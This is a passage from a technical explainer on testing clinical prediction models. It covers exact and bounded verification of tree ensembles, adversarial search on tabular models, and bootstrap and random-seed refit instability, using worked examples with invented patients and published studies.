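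A solver of this kind checks whether any change up to a given size flips the prediction. To find the smallest such change, the tester runs the solver repeatedly, halving the range of possible sizes each time. Ten runs narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001.

For larger models, Chen and colleagues settle for a lower bound, a distance within which they can prove that no flip exists. They draw a graph with a point for every leaf within the limit and join two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example, the graph would have no line between "creatinine below 1.42" and "creatinine at least 1.56". A set of leaves, one from each tree, is possible exactly when every pair is joined. The method checks the combinations within small groups of trees, usually two to four, and adds up the worst result from each group. Larger groups take longer but give a tighter bound, which is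 exact if one group contains all the trees.

The table shows average results for three of the boosted models, with each input feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Distance is the largest change made to any single feature. The last column comes from a search for changes that flip the prediction, so it gives only an upper bound on the smallest such change.

| Dataset | Lower bound (time per row) | Exact distance (time per row) | Found by search |
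|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 (0.001 s) | 0.210 (0.012 s) | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 (0.018 s) | 0.049 (0.061 s) | 0.064 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0022 (1.3 s) | 0.0028 (68 min) | 0.015 |

On the two medical datasets, the exact method needed less than a tenth of a second per patient, so the worst-case theory is no reason to avoid exact methods for a small clinical model. But a diabetes model that Chen and colleagues examined in more detail had only 20 trees, so these times are weak evidence of how long the method would take on a hospital model with several hundred deep trees.

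A distance of 0.049 is also hard to interpret until it is converted into clinical units. If the creatinine values in a dataset run from 0.4 to 12.4 mg/dL, it corresponds to 0.59 mg/dL, or about seven error SDs. If the developer first excludes dialysis patients and the highest value drops to 3.4 mg/dL, it corresponds to 0.15 mg/dL, or less than two error SDs. The figures are also averages, and some patients will be much closer to a flip.

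Chen and colleagues' method works for any box around the patient, so each column can have its own limit. A tester can, for example, allow two error SDs in each laboratory result and no change in age. For Patient B under the logistic model, the worst row in this box lowers the log-odds by 2 × 0.164 = 0.33, which is less than B's margin of 0.499, so no combination of errors within those limits can flip B's prediction. A tester can also give one input an unlimited range and fix all the others to identify inputs that cannot change the patient's class on their own.

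### Models that are easier to check

These methods date from 2016 to 2019, and model size remains a problem for the exact ones. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) applied Kantchelian and colleagues' formulation to random forests with a current solver. Solving time still rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. On three of the four datasets they discuss, predictions from deeper trees also seemed to flip after smaller changes, while the number of trees had little effect once there were enough of them. This adds some support to Einziger and colleagues' suggestion that deep trees are more fragile, although none of the four datasets is clinical.

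*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) changes the model to make it easier to check. In what the paper calls a large-spread ensemble, split points for the same input variable in different trees are more than twice the limit apart. A change within the limit can then cross that variable's splits in only one tree, so the harmful changes for different trees never conflict. Adding up each tree's worst output, otherwise a shortcut, therefore gives an exact answer, and the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

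In the two-tree example, the creatinine splits at 1.42 and 1.56 are 1.75 error SDs apart, so the pair is large-spread for any limit below 0.875 SDs. With a limit of 0.8 SDs, tree 1's output must stay at −0.50 and tree 2's can fall to −0.58. The worst total is therefore −1.08, which proves that A's class is stable within that limit. With a limit of just over one SD, the pair is no longer large-spread, and the shortcut gives −1.14, a total that no input can produce.

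The fast method applies when the limit is on the largest change to any one input. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard when the limit is on straight-line distance or the number of inputs changed, although they provide a slower method that they say performs well in practice. The training algorithm also has fewer splits to choose from, because each new tree must avoid split points too close to those of earlier trees, and training may have to stop early. With a limit of 0.16 mg/dL, or two error SDs, at most 11 trees could split on creatinine between 0.5 and 4.0 mg/dL. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that their models are accurate enough for practical use, but they tested them on two image datasets and one of spam web pages. The restriction could reduce accuracy more in clinical data, where a few laboratory values may carry most of the information.

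### Beyond the recorded row

A proof for one row covers only changes from the recorded values, and those values already contain error. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this problem using one small tree and two almost identical test sets of ten rows. Accuracy is 0.9 on both, but the share of rows whose predictions are both correct and stable is 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because a few points in the second are slightly closer to the boundary.

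They propose a stricter property, resilience. A prediction is resilient if it is correct and would be stable at both the recorded row and every other row in a surrounding neighbourhood. In the example, resilience is 0.4 on both test sets. When the neighbourhood and the permitted change use the same distance measure, checking stability across the neighbourhood is equivalent to checking it at the recorded row with the two distances added together. For Patient B, a neighbourhood of one error SD and a permitted change of two add up to three SDs in each input. The worst case lowers the log-odds by 0.492, so B's predicted class stays the same by a margin of less than 0.01.

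No useful model can be stable everywhere. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that if the decision boundary depends on any continuous input, a requirement that predictions be stable for every possible row will always have counterexamples. Some pair of possible patients will lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's input space is sensitive to changes in selected inputs, such as age or sex. Naik and colleagues divide the space into the boxes created by all the splits in all the trees, then count the boxes from which a change in those inputs alone would move the score by more than a set amount. Their tool, XCount, estimates this count with a guaranteed error margin, and they tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

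This count describes the whole model, so it cannot replace a check on one patient. It also gives every box the same weight, regardless of the box's size or whether any patient falls inside it. Distance is the number of splits crossed, so a change of 0.01 mg/dL could count for more than a change of 1 mg/dL. A developer might use the count to compare two versions of a model. Naik and colleagues report, for instance, that it fell when they trained models with regularisation, which discourages overly complex fits.

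### Searching for a flip

Proving that no small change flips a prediction is much harder for large neural networks, including tabular foundation models, so a tester usually has to search for a flip instead. Anyone can check a flip the search finds by running the altered row through the model, but a failed search doesn't prove that no flip exists, because a better search might have found one.

Search methods can give very different results on the same model. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search that starts from a row that already has the opposite class and moves it towards the original, changing the leaf reached in one tree at a time. On a model of handwritten digits with 200 trees for each of ten classes, the changes it found were on average 2.07 times as large as the exact minimum. It took 0.24 seconds per image, compared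 with 375 seconds for the exact method. Three other search methods found changes 4.0, 8.4 and 13.9 times as large as the minimum, which would make the model seem much more robust than it is.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the jagged boundaries of tree models. A search that follows the boundary in small steps can get stuck if the next improvement requires a short move away from the original row.

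Clinical tables have the added difficulty that most altered rows break some rule. Djilani and colleagues used methods that Simonetto and colleagues had designed for tables with such rules. CAPGD follows the slope of the model's error. At each step it does the following:

1. It changes the inputs in the direction that makes the correct class less likely, with a penalty for breaking a rule.
2. It brings the row back within the distance limit.
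3. It repairs the row so that it obeys the rules, for instance by keeping a minimum below an average.
4. It adjusts the size of later steps according to the progress so far.

On the invented logistic model, CAPGD would move in the right direction from the start, lowering A's creatinine and lactate together. CAPGD cannot run on tree models because they have no usable slope.

MOEVA is an evolutionary search that doesn't need the model's gradient. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and randomly changes them, and selects the best for the next round. It judges each row by how unlikely the correct class has become, how far the row is from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules. It is slower than CAPGD but often finds flips that CAPGD misses, so the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA.

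### The intensive care results

Djilani and colleagues applied these searches to WIDS, the intensive care survival dataset. They measured robust accuracy only for patients in the positive class, so it equals recall after the search. The earlier comparison of model types used results from the full search. Results from the gradient search alone show how much the choice of method matters.

| Model | Recall before search (%) | After CAPGD (%) | After CAA (%) |
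|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 77.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

With CAPGD alone, TabPFNv2 would have looked considerably more robust than TabICL, but after the full search the two were almost equally robust. STG's result barely changed, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model is robust.

The final column is also an upper limit on the recall that would remain after a perfect search. MOEVA ran for 100 rounds by default. Djilani and colleagues varied this number between 50 and 200 for the two foundation models, and longer searches found more flips on the intensive care data.

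They also took rows altered to flip one model's predictions and tested them on other models. XGBoost's recall fell from 80.4% to 73.2% on rows that CAA altered for STG, to 56.7% on rows altered for TabICL, and to 35.7% under a direct search. The random forest's recall fell to 11.9% on rows altered for TabNet, close to the 11.0% from a direct search. A hospital that cannot search a vendor's model directly could search a substitute model instead, but it might find only a fraction of the flips.

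The practical meaning of these results depends on the distance limit of 0.5. Djilani and colleagues describe it as an attack budget, not as an amount of creatinine or blood pressure. Converting it to clinical units requires a scale for the columns and a distance measure, and common choices give very different answers. The table shows what 0.5 would allow for creatinine in the invented hospital, where values range from 0.4 to 12.4 mg/dL, the population SD is 1.2 and the error SD is 0.08. The last column assumes that the search spreads its changes evenly over 186 inputs, the number in WIDS.

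| Scale of the columns | Distance measure | Largest change in creatinine (mg/dL) | Change if spread evenly (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | largest single change | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 to 1 | straight line | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| Population SD | largest single change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Population SD | straight line | 0.6 | 0.04 |

In the first three rows, even a change spread evenly across the inputs shifts every input of similar precision by at least five error SDs, which measurement error would essentially never produce. In the last row, the shift is only about half an error SD. If the error in a typical column were a tenth of its population SD, the combined error across 186 columns would usually have a length of about √186 × 0.1 = 1.4, well beyond the limit of 0.5.

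Even then, measurement error would flip a prediction much less often than one would expect from the table of recall, because random errors in 186 columns mostly cancel out in the score.

Smaller limits would be more informative about measurement error. The lowest that Djilani and colleagues tried was 0.25, again for the foundation models. Recall on the intensive care data kept falling as the limit rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, so the result depends on the limit chosen. Yet Gerlach and colleagues observe that, to their knowledge, researchers have chosen such limits arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead pick the limit at which about 10% of a random forest's correct predictions become vulnerable. That helps to compare training methods, but a hospital needs a limit based on its laboratory's errors rather than the model's behaviour.

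### AURORA and the limits of a plausibility score

AURORA is an open-source tool that tries to separate realistic flips from unrealistic ones automatically. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built it to run up to five search methods on a model and combine the results in a score from 0 to 100. It measures the distance between an original and an altered row by adding the straight-line distance for scaled numeric columns to the number of differences in the categorical ones. Flips count in full up to a plausibility threshold:

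plausibility threshold = 2C + Σ |median of numeric column j|

where C is the number of categorical inputs. The 2 is there because the table has a separate yes-or-no column for each category, so a switch from one category to another changes two columns. Beyond the threshold, a flip counts for less and less. At twice the threshold it has a tenth of its original weight.

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on a model that detects network intrusions, using 1,000 rows with two numeric and two categorical inputs. HopSkipJump, a standard search, flipped 81.8% of the predictions when it could ignore the structure of the table. It did so by producing nonsensical rows, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. AURORA's adjustment reduced this success rate to 0.12%. When the rows had to be valid, the same search flipped 42.9% of the predictions, and AURORA left that figure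 unchanged.

Checking for validity is worthwhile, but the median is a poor guide to how far an input can plausibly move because it contains no information about measurement error. Suppose a hospital scales its columns from 0 to 1, ages run from 18 to 98 with a median of 65, and creatinine runs from 0.4 to 12.4 mg/dL with a median of 1.0. Age would add 0.59 to the plausibility threshold and creatinine only 0.05, even though only creatinine has measurement error. If the hospital instead scaled each column to have a mean of zero, symmetrical columns would have medians near zero and would add almost nothing.

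The categorical part of the threshold is too generous for clinical use. In the intrusion study, the threshold was about 4.03, and the two categorical inputs contributed 4 of that. A search could therefore replace both categories in a row and still receive full weight. The typical distance of 4.0 for the valid HopSkipJump rows suggests that this often happened. In a hospital, the equivalent would be treating a patient's record as plausible after changing every diagnosis in it. A table of coding error rates would be a much better basis for the categorical part.

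The combined score can also make a model look more robust when the searches are unsuited to tabular data. With suitable searches, the intrusion model scored 65 ("robust") on average across the methods and 13 ("not robust") when only the most effective methods counted. With unsuitable searches, the corresponding scores were 83 and 73. Silva and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness, warning that a user could misjudge the model in this way. The score rises because AURORA discounts an invalid flip almost to zero, treating it much like a failed attempt. An invalid row is not evidence of robustness, so a tester would do better to leave it out.

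Averaging over search methods has a similar effect. In the intrusion model, zeroth-order optimisation found no flips, while A2PM flipped 89.2% of the predictions with small, valid changes. One valid flip is enough to show that a prediction can change, so the most successful search is the relevant one for each patient.

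## Testing whether retraining changes a patient's class

Unlike the simulations and searches so far, which changed a patient's row, a test for refit instability changes the model. A hospital usually has only one model, so a tester has to build others that the same developers could equally well have produced, then check how each classifies the same patients.

### The bootstrap procedure

The model's coefficients would have been slightly different if the developers had recruited different patients from the same population. Collecting new samples is expensive, so statisticians imitate them with the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the existing dataset and puts each one back before the next draw. The new sample therefore contains some patients more than once and leaves others out. Riley and Collins report that Altman and Andersen used the method in 1989 to put an interval around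 each patient's predicted risk from a survival model. The intervals were markedly wider than those calculated from the fitted model alone.

Riley and Collins recommend the following check for every newly developed model:

1. Use the original model to predict the risk of every patient in the development dataset.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from that dataset.
3. Build a new model on the sample, repeating every step that produced the original.
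4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store the predictions together, so that each patient has one from the original model and at least 200 from the refits.
7. Summarise how much each patient's predictions vary.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If the developers used an automatic procedure to select inputs or tune a penalty, every refit has to repeat it, because a different sample could have led to different choices. Refitting only the final coefficients would make the model look more stable than it is. Some decisions, such as choosing the shape of a curve by eye, are hard to automate, and Riley and Collins accept that testers may have to compromise on these.

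Riley and Collins's random forests for predicting death after a heart attack show how much instability depends on the way a model is built. For each patient, they averaged the absolute differences between the original risk and the risks from the refits, and called this the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE). It measures instability rather than error in the usual sense, since the patient's true risk is unknown. With 752 patients and trees limited to a depth of 3, the average MAPE was 0.019. It rose to 0.045 when they grew the forest on 452 of the patients and used the other 300 to recalibrate it, repeating the random split in every refit. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow without limit, it was 0.047, and the refits gave patients with an original risk of 0.1 risks ranging from 0 to 0.5.

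The bootstrap can exaggerate the instability of very flexible models. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original patients, whereas the original model was trained on all of them. A forest with deep trees can come close to memorising its training patients, so part of the difference between the original and refitted predictions arises because the refitted model was not trained on some of the patients it scores. A tester with enough data can avoid this by scoring only patients who were not in any training sample. Riley and Collins call for more research on how well the bootstrap and other resampling methods measure instability.

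The procedure also covers only the population that supplied the original data. A real update often adds more recent patients, who may have received different care, so it can change more predictions than the bootstrap suggests.

### The instability plot and the classification instability index

The prediction instability plot shows every patient's risk under the original model on the horizontal axis and under each refit on the vertical axis, so each patient is a column of dots. In a stable model, the dots stay close to the diagonal. Riley and Collins suggest adding lines at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which enclose the central 95% of the refitted risks. To see changes of class, a tester can also mark the decision threshold with a vertical and a horizontal line. The dots in the upper left and lower right quadrants are then the predictions whose class changed.

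A patient's classification instability index is the share of refits that put the patient in a different class from the original model. If the original model puts a patient in the treatment class and 74 of 200 refits do not, the index is 37%. Its standard error is 3.4 percentage points, which 1,000 refits would reduce to 1.5. A plot of the index against the original model's predicted risk shows how far from the threshold the instability extends.

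### Four levels of stability

A model's predictions can be stable on average but unstable for individuals. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability, which they illustrate with a simulated population whose average risk is 0.5. One input affects the outcome and 10 others are noise. They developed 1,000 logistic regression models, each on a new random sample, and applied all of them to the same 100,000 people. The models used a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and can remove an input altogether. The table shows the results for training samples of 100 people.

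| Level | What should stay the same | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average predicted risk | 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of models |
| 2 | The distribution of predicted risks | Noticeably different shapes |
| 3 | The average risk in a subgroup | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 in a low-risk subgroup |
| 4 | One person's predicted risk | 0.14 to 0.85 for a person with a true risk of about 0.5 |

The average predicted risk varies least because increases for some people cancel decreases for others. For this example, Riley and Collins calculate that developers need at least 385 people to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. At that size the calibration curves were fairly steady, but individual risks still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, a person with a true risk of 0.5 could receive a prediction about 0.1 too high or too low.

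Stability in subgroups matters for fairness, because a model may be less reliable for groups with few patients in the training data. In one of the heart attack models, the average MAPE was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. Riley and Collins consider this gap small and think it may arise because the model predicted slightly higher risks for women, and higher predictions tend to vary more. But a treatment threshold applies to one patient at a time, so whether retraining changes a patient's class depends on stability at the fourth level, that of individual patients.

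### An example at a threshold of 0.1

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a general practitioner who considers prescribing a statin when a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. The prescription would be hard to defend if many equally valid models put the same patient's risk below 10%. The statin example is only an illustration, and the paper's figures for the 10% threshold come from models of death after a heart attack.

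When Riley and colleagues trained on all 40,830 heart attack patients, the classification instability index was small except very close to the threshold. They then repeated this with a random 500 patients, 35 of whom died. Some patients with an original risk of 0.2, twice the threshold, had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below it under a different model. Their margin in log-odds is 0.81, about eight times Patient A's. Across the refits, the predicted risk for such a patient ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 in the full data.

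The c-statistic did not reveal the instability. It was between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the small model's refits, and it was slightly higher for the original small model than for the model built on the full data.

*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a larger sample. The study used information from pregnancy and the weeks after birth to predict poor mental health at age 7 in 6,021 English children, then applied Riley and Collins's checks. At a threshold of 0.08, the index was close to zero for most children, but higher for those near the threshold. The average MAPE was 0.008. For a child with an original risk of 0.2, the central 95% of refitted risks ran from 0.10 to 0.30, entirely above the threshold.

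The average MAPE makes the model look slightly more stable than it is, because half of the children had a predicted risk of 0.04 or less and their risks had little room to vary. Stability is also not evidence of accuracy, since a model that gave every child the same risk would be perfectly stable but useless. Of the 750 children above the threshold, only 94 had poor mental health at age 7, and the model missed another 210 who did.

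### Patient A under retraining

If refitted log-odds in the invented logistic model are normally distributed around the original score with an SD of 0.30, the index is Φ(−0.099/0.30), or about 37%, for Patient A, whose margin is 0.099, and about 5% for Patient B, whose margin is 0.499. Retraining would therefore change A's class more often than measurement error, which changes it about 20% of the time.

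Miller and Blume propose a different measure, the empirical decision flip rate (eDFR), which compares the refits with each other instead of with an original model. With B refits there are B(B − 1)/2 pairs, and

eDFR = number of pairs that disagree about the patient's class / [B(B − 1)/2]

If a share p of the refits puts the patient below the threshold, two refits picked at random disagree with probability about 2p(1 − p). For A, this is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 47%.

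They also define the empirical prediction interval width (ePIW), the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's refitted risks. It does not depend on a threshold. The central 95% of A's refitted log-odds runs from −1.59 to −0.41, which corresponds to risks of 0.17 to 0.40 and an ePIW of 0.23.

| | Margin (log-odds) | Classification instability index | eDFR | Interval width |
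|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.099 | 37% | 47% | 0.23 |
| Patient B | 0.499 | 5% | 9% | 0.26 |

B's interval is wider than A's because B's risk is closer to 0.5, but B's class is much more stable. The tester can therefore tell little from the width about a class's stability without also knowing the threshold.

A's eDFR of 47% is close to the maximum, so A's class under retraining is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss. Miller and Blume describe the measure as ranging from 0 to 1, but it can reach 1 only with two refits. Disagreement is greatest when the B refits split evenly between the two classes, which gives an eDFR of B/(2(B − 1)). For the 100 refits that Miller and Blume use, this maximum is 0.505.

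The index can exceed one half, which makes it more informative than the eDFR when the original model is unusual. Suppose the refits gave A an average log-odds of −1.2 instead of −1.0, with the same SD. About 63% of them would then put A below the threshold, so the index would be 63%, and the hospital would know that its model is in the minority. The eDFR would still be 47%.

Neither figure is exactly the chance that next year's model will disagree with the current one, because both models' scores contain random variation, as two blood tests would. If the new model is trained on a fresh sample of the same size, the difference between the scores has an SD of √2 × 0.30 = 0.42, and the chance of disagreement is about 41% for A and 12% for B. These percentages assume no other information about where the scores would settle with unlimited data.

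### New training data or a new random seed

An SD of 0.30 is realistic for a small training set. In Miller and Blume's simulation, described earlier, patients had five inputs, only three of which affected the outcome, and every refit scored the same 10,000 test patients. With 500 training patients, the widths of 0.26 for logistic regression and 0.49 for the two-layer network correspond to SDs of roughly 0.27 and 0.56 in log-odds.

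Samples of 5,000 reduced both widths by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, as expected if the variation came from sampling. By the same rule, ten times as much training data would reduce A's refit SD to 0.095 and the index to 15%, but A would still be a borderline patient.

The table shows how often the refits, each trained on 500 patients, disagreed about a patient's class. The threshold was about 0.53. In the last column, only the random seed changed between refits. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which training uses the patients.

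| True risk | Logistic regression, new data | Two-layer network, new data | Two-layer network, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.127 | 0.022 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.398 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.313 | 0.404 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.121 | 0.038 |

Both models were very unstable near the threshold, since the maximum is about one half. The proportional difference between them was larger a little further away, at true risks between 0.3 and 0.4, where the network's eDFR was about five times that of logistic regression. A patient's class is therefore uncertain over a much wider range of scores with the network than with logistic regression.

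Miller and Blume claim that, for their networks, a new seed alone causes variation "comparable in magnitude" to that from new training data. Their interval widths support this only partly. The next table gives the widths for true risks between 0.4 and 0.5. It includes a logistic regression trained, like the networks, by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients a few patients at a time in random order.

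| Model | Training patients | Width, new data | Width, new seed | Seed width as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 500 | 0.389 | 0.107 | 28% |
| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 28% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 35% |
| One-layer network | 5,000 | 0.128 | 0.069 | 54% |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 60% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 92% |

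For the networks, changing the seed at 500 patients produced just over a quarter of the width that new data did, so "comparable" is too strong. The word is fairer at 5,000, because the extra data reduced the sampling variation much more than the seed variation. Each seed result comes from a single training set, and another set could give a somewhat different width.

The last row suggests that flexibility is not the only cause. This logistic regression has just six coefficients and one best solution, yet changing the seed varied its predictions almost as much as changing the data, probably because training stopped at slightly different points near the solution. When Miller and Blume fitted the same kind of model with a standard deterministic solver, the seed had no effect. A developer who finds seed variation in a simple model should therefore check the training method first.

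Seed variation matters even when it is the smaller source of instability, because it can change a patient's class without the new evidence that retraining on new patients provides. Developers can easily measure it without new data and reduce it by averaging the predictions of several networks.

Miller and Blume cite earlier evidence of the problem in clinical models. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained the same deep learning model repeatedly on identical data, and the runs ranked the high-risk patients in significantly different orders. Such differences matter most when places are limited. If a hospital offers a programme to the 50 patients with the highest scores, a patient whose own score stays the same can lose a place because other patients' scores rise.

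### Wide ranges that leave the class unchanged

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with data from GUSTO-I, the heart attack treatment trial that Riley and Collins also used. They drew training sets of 500 or 5,000 patients without replacement and tested the models on 10,000 others. About 7% of patients died within 30 days, and the decision threshold was also about 0.07. The network's predicted risks again varied much more than those from logistic regression.

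Patients with high predicted risks had the widest intervals, but many of them stayed in the same class because their whole interval lay above 0.07. To see why, suppose two invented patients both have a refit SD of 0.5 in log-odds.

| Original risk | Central 95% of refitted risks | Width | Classification instability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 0.44 | practically 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.16 | 39% |

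The interval is almost three times as wide for the patient with a risk of 0.40 as for the patient with a risk of 0.08. But the first patient's risk would have to fall by more than four SDs to cross the threshold, while a change of 0.3 SDs is enough for the second. In the earlier simulation the threshold was close to 0.5, where risks vary most, so the patients with the widest intervals also changed class most often. A tester who has seen only balanced data like this could easily mistake that pattern for a general rule.

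A wide interval above the threshold can still matter if clinicians use the predicted risk for more than this classification. Miller and Blume point out that an erratic estimate of mortality may undermine a doctor's confidence in the model even when the patient is clearly at high risk. A second threshold, such as one for admission to intensive care, could also fall inside the interval.

In GUSTO-I, equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models perform equally well. Mortality was 7%, so a model that predicts survival for everybody is 93% accurate. Miller and Blume also compared the models' log loss, which is a better test because it penalises confident wrong predictions.

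### Changing the method instead of the data

Developers also choose a type of model and its settings, and another competent team could have chosen differently. With the random forest and the support vector machine included, patient 195's predictions in the thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues divide as follows at the threshold of 0.02:

| Model | Predicted risk | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.00 | negative |
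| Logistic regression | 0.011 | negative |
| Neural network | 0.012 | negative |
| Ridge regression | 0.028 | positive |
| Support vector machine | 0.10 | positive |

Six of the ten pairs disagree, which is the most possible with five models. This is another reason to interpret an eDFR relative to its maximum.

Sampling variation probably explains little of the disagreement between the two regressions. The dataset had only six inputs and 1,146 patients with a clot, and the researchers calculated that logistic regression needed at least 48 such patients. Either regression might therefore be stable under a bootstrap, but switching from one to the other would still change patient 195's class.

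Smaller choices can have similar effects. Before training, developers set hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth of a tree, usually by trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best on some performance measure. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) varied that measure. They used 15 measures, including the AUC, to tune four kinds of tree-based model on Dutch general practice records. They did this for three outcomes (dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer), which produced 180 models. For each outcome, the training patients and candidate inputs stayed the same.

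Many of the models had similar AUCs but gave individual patients very different risks. One patient's risk ranged from 1.5% to 51% across models that used the same algorithm. The paper describes these as colorectal cancer models but reports them under the dementia task, so it is unclear which disease the figures refer to. Some comparisons, though, were between models of unequal quality. With AdaBoost, a form of boosted trees, most tuning measures produced models whose AUC was at least 10% lower than that of the best three.

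Vereijken and colleagues also compared predicted classes with those of the model tuned for AUC, and the agreement was mostly above 70%. They write that around 13,002 of the 43,342 test patients in the lung cancer task were classified differently. That number is 30% of the test set, calculated from the 70% figure rather than by counting patients. Since agreement was mostly above 70%, most pairs of models would have disagreed about fewer patients.

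Yet 70% agreement can be close to chance. Two unrelated models that each put a random 20% of patients above the threshold would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patients on average. Vereijken and colleagues also set the threshold at each model's average predicted risk, so some patients may have changed class because the threshold moved, even if their predicted risk did not. To isolate the effect of tuning on a clinical decision, a tester should keep the hospital's threshold fixed and report how many patients changed class in each direction.

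### Decision boundary instability as a formal measure

A hospital choosing between several methods may want one figure for how much each method's boundary moves when the training sample changes. Sun and colleagues developed decision boundary instability (DBI) for this purpose. They work mainly with linear classifiers, which calculate

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and assign a patient to one class or the other according to whether f(x) is above or below zero. In the invented model, f(x) is the log-odds plus 1.099. A different training sample changes the intercept b and the weights w, which shifts or tilts the boundary.

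The variance of f(x) across training samples depends on the scale of the scores, as the margin does, so it is not a fair measure of this movement. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling. They describe DBI as a weighted version of the decision function's asymptotic variance, which is the variance across training samples that statistical theory predicts when the samples are large.

Rescaling expresses the boundary's movement in clinical units. For patient A, a 70-year-old with a lactate of 2.0, the original boundary is at a creatinine of 1.38 mg/dL. If the refitted log-odds vary with an SD of 0.30 and the creatinine weight stays close to 0.8, the boundary moves with an SD of about 0.30/0.8 = 0.38 mg/dL, nearly five times the measurement error in A's creatinine. Doubling all the weights would double both the SD of the log-odds and the creatinine weight, leaving the result unchanged.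 This example covers only one combination of age and lactate.

Sun and colleagues use DBI to choose between classifiers that are about equally accurate:

1. Estimate each classifier's error rate on new patients by fivefold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, five times over.
2. Refit the classifiers with random weights on the training patients, 100 times in their experiments, to get a 90% confidence interval for the difference between each error rate and the lowest one.
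3. Discard the classifiers whose interval excludes zero.
4. Choose the remaining classifier with the smallest DBI.

They prove that, with enough data, the procedure selects a classifier with both the lowest error rate and the lowest DBI. In a small clinical dataset, the confidence intervals will be wide, so the third step may keep a classifier that is noticeably less accurate than the best one. The fourth step may then choose that classifier because it is stable.

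The error rate also counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which doesn't suit a decision with a deliberately low threshold, such as the one in the thrombosis study. A hospital could keep the two-stage approach but compare the models at its own threshold, using a measure that weights the two mistakes appropriately. It would still need the classification instability index for individual patients, because a single DBI for the whole boundary could not distinguish Patient A from Patient B.

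## Judging whether a changed prediction matters

The tests described so far count changes in predicted class, whether caused by a noisy blood result or a new training sample. They do not measure how much patients lose when their predicted class changes, and there is a good argument that patients usually lose very little.

### Why flips near the threshold cost little

The argument builds on *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose treatment gives a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and does a harm H to a patient who would not. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected gain from treatment is

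pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero when p = H/(B + H), so the right threshold is t = H/(B + H). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H). In terms of t,

expected gain = (p − t)(B + H)

The gain therefore shrinks to nothing as the patient's risk approaches the threshold, where treating and not treating are equally good on average.

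The invented model's threshold of 0.25 is right if H = 1 and B = 3. Patient A's risk of 0.269 is 0.019 above the threshold, so A gains 0.019 × 4 = 0.08 from treatment on average, in units where one unnecessary treatment does a harm of 1. If noise wrongly flips the prediction and A goes untreated, A loses that 0.08. Patient B would lose 0.104 × 4 = 0.42 from a wrong flip, but noise almost never flips B's prediction.

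The same reasoning gives the loss for a whole cohort. Near the threshold, a margin of m in log-odds is a difference in risk of about t(1 − t)m. Weighting each flip by its cost and adding up the patients on both sides gives

expected loss per patient ≈ ½ × f × t(1 − t) × (B + H) × s²

where f is the density of patients at the threshold and s is the SD of the noise in log-odds. With the earlier values of f = 0.25 and s = 0.119, the loss is 0.0013 per patient. The 24 flips in every 1,000 patients together do about as much harm as 1.3 unnecessary treatments. Doubling the noise would double the number of flips but quadruple the harm, because the average flip would involve a patient twice as far from the threshold.

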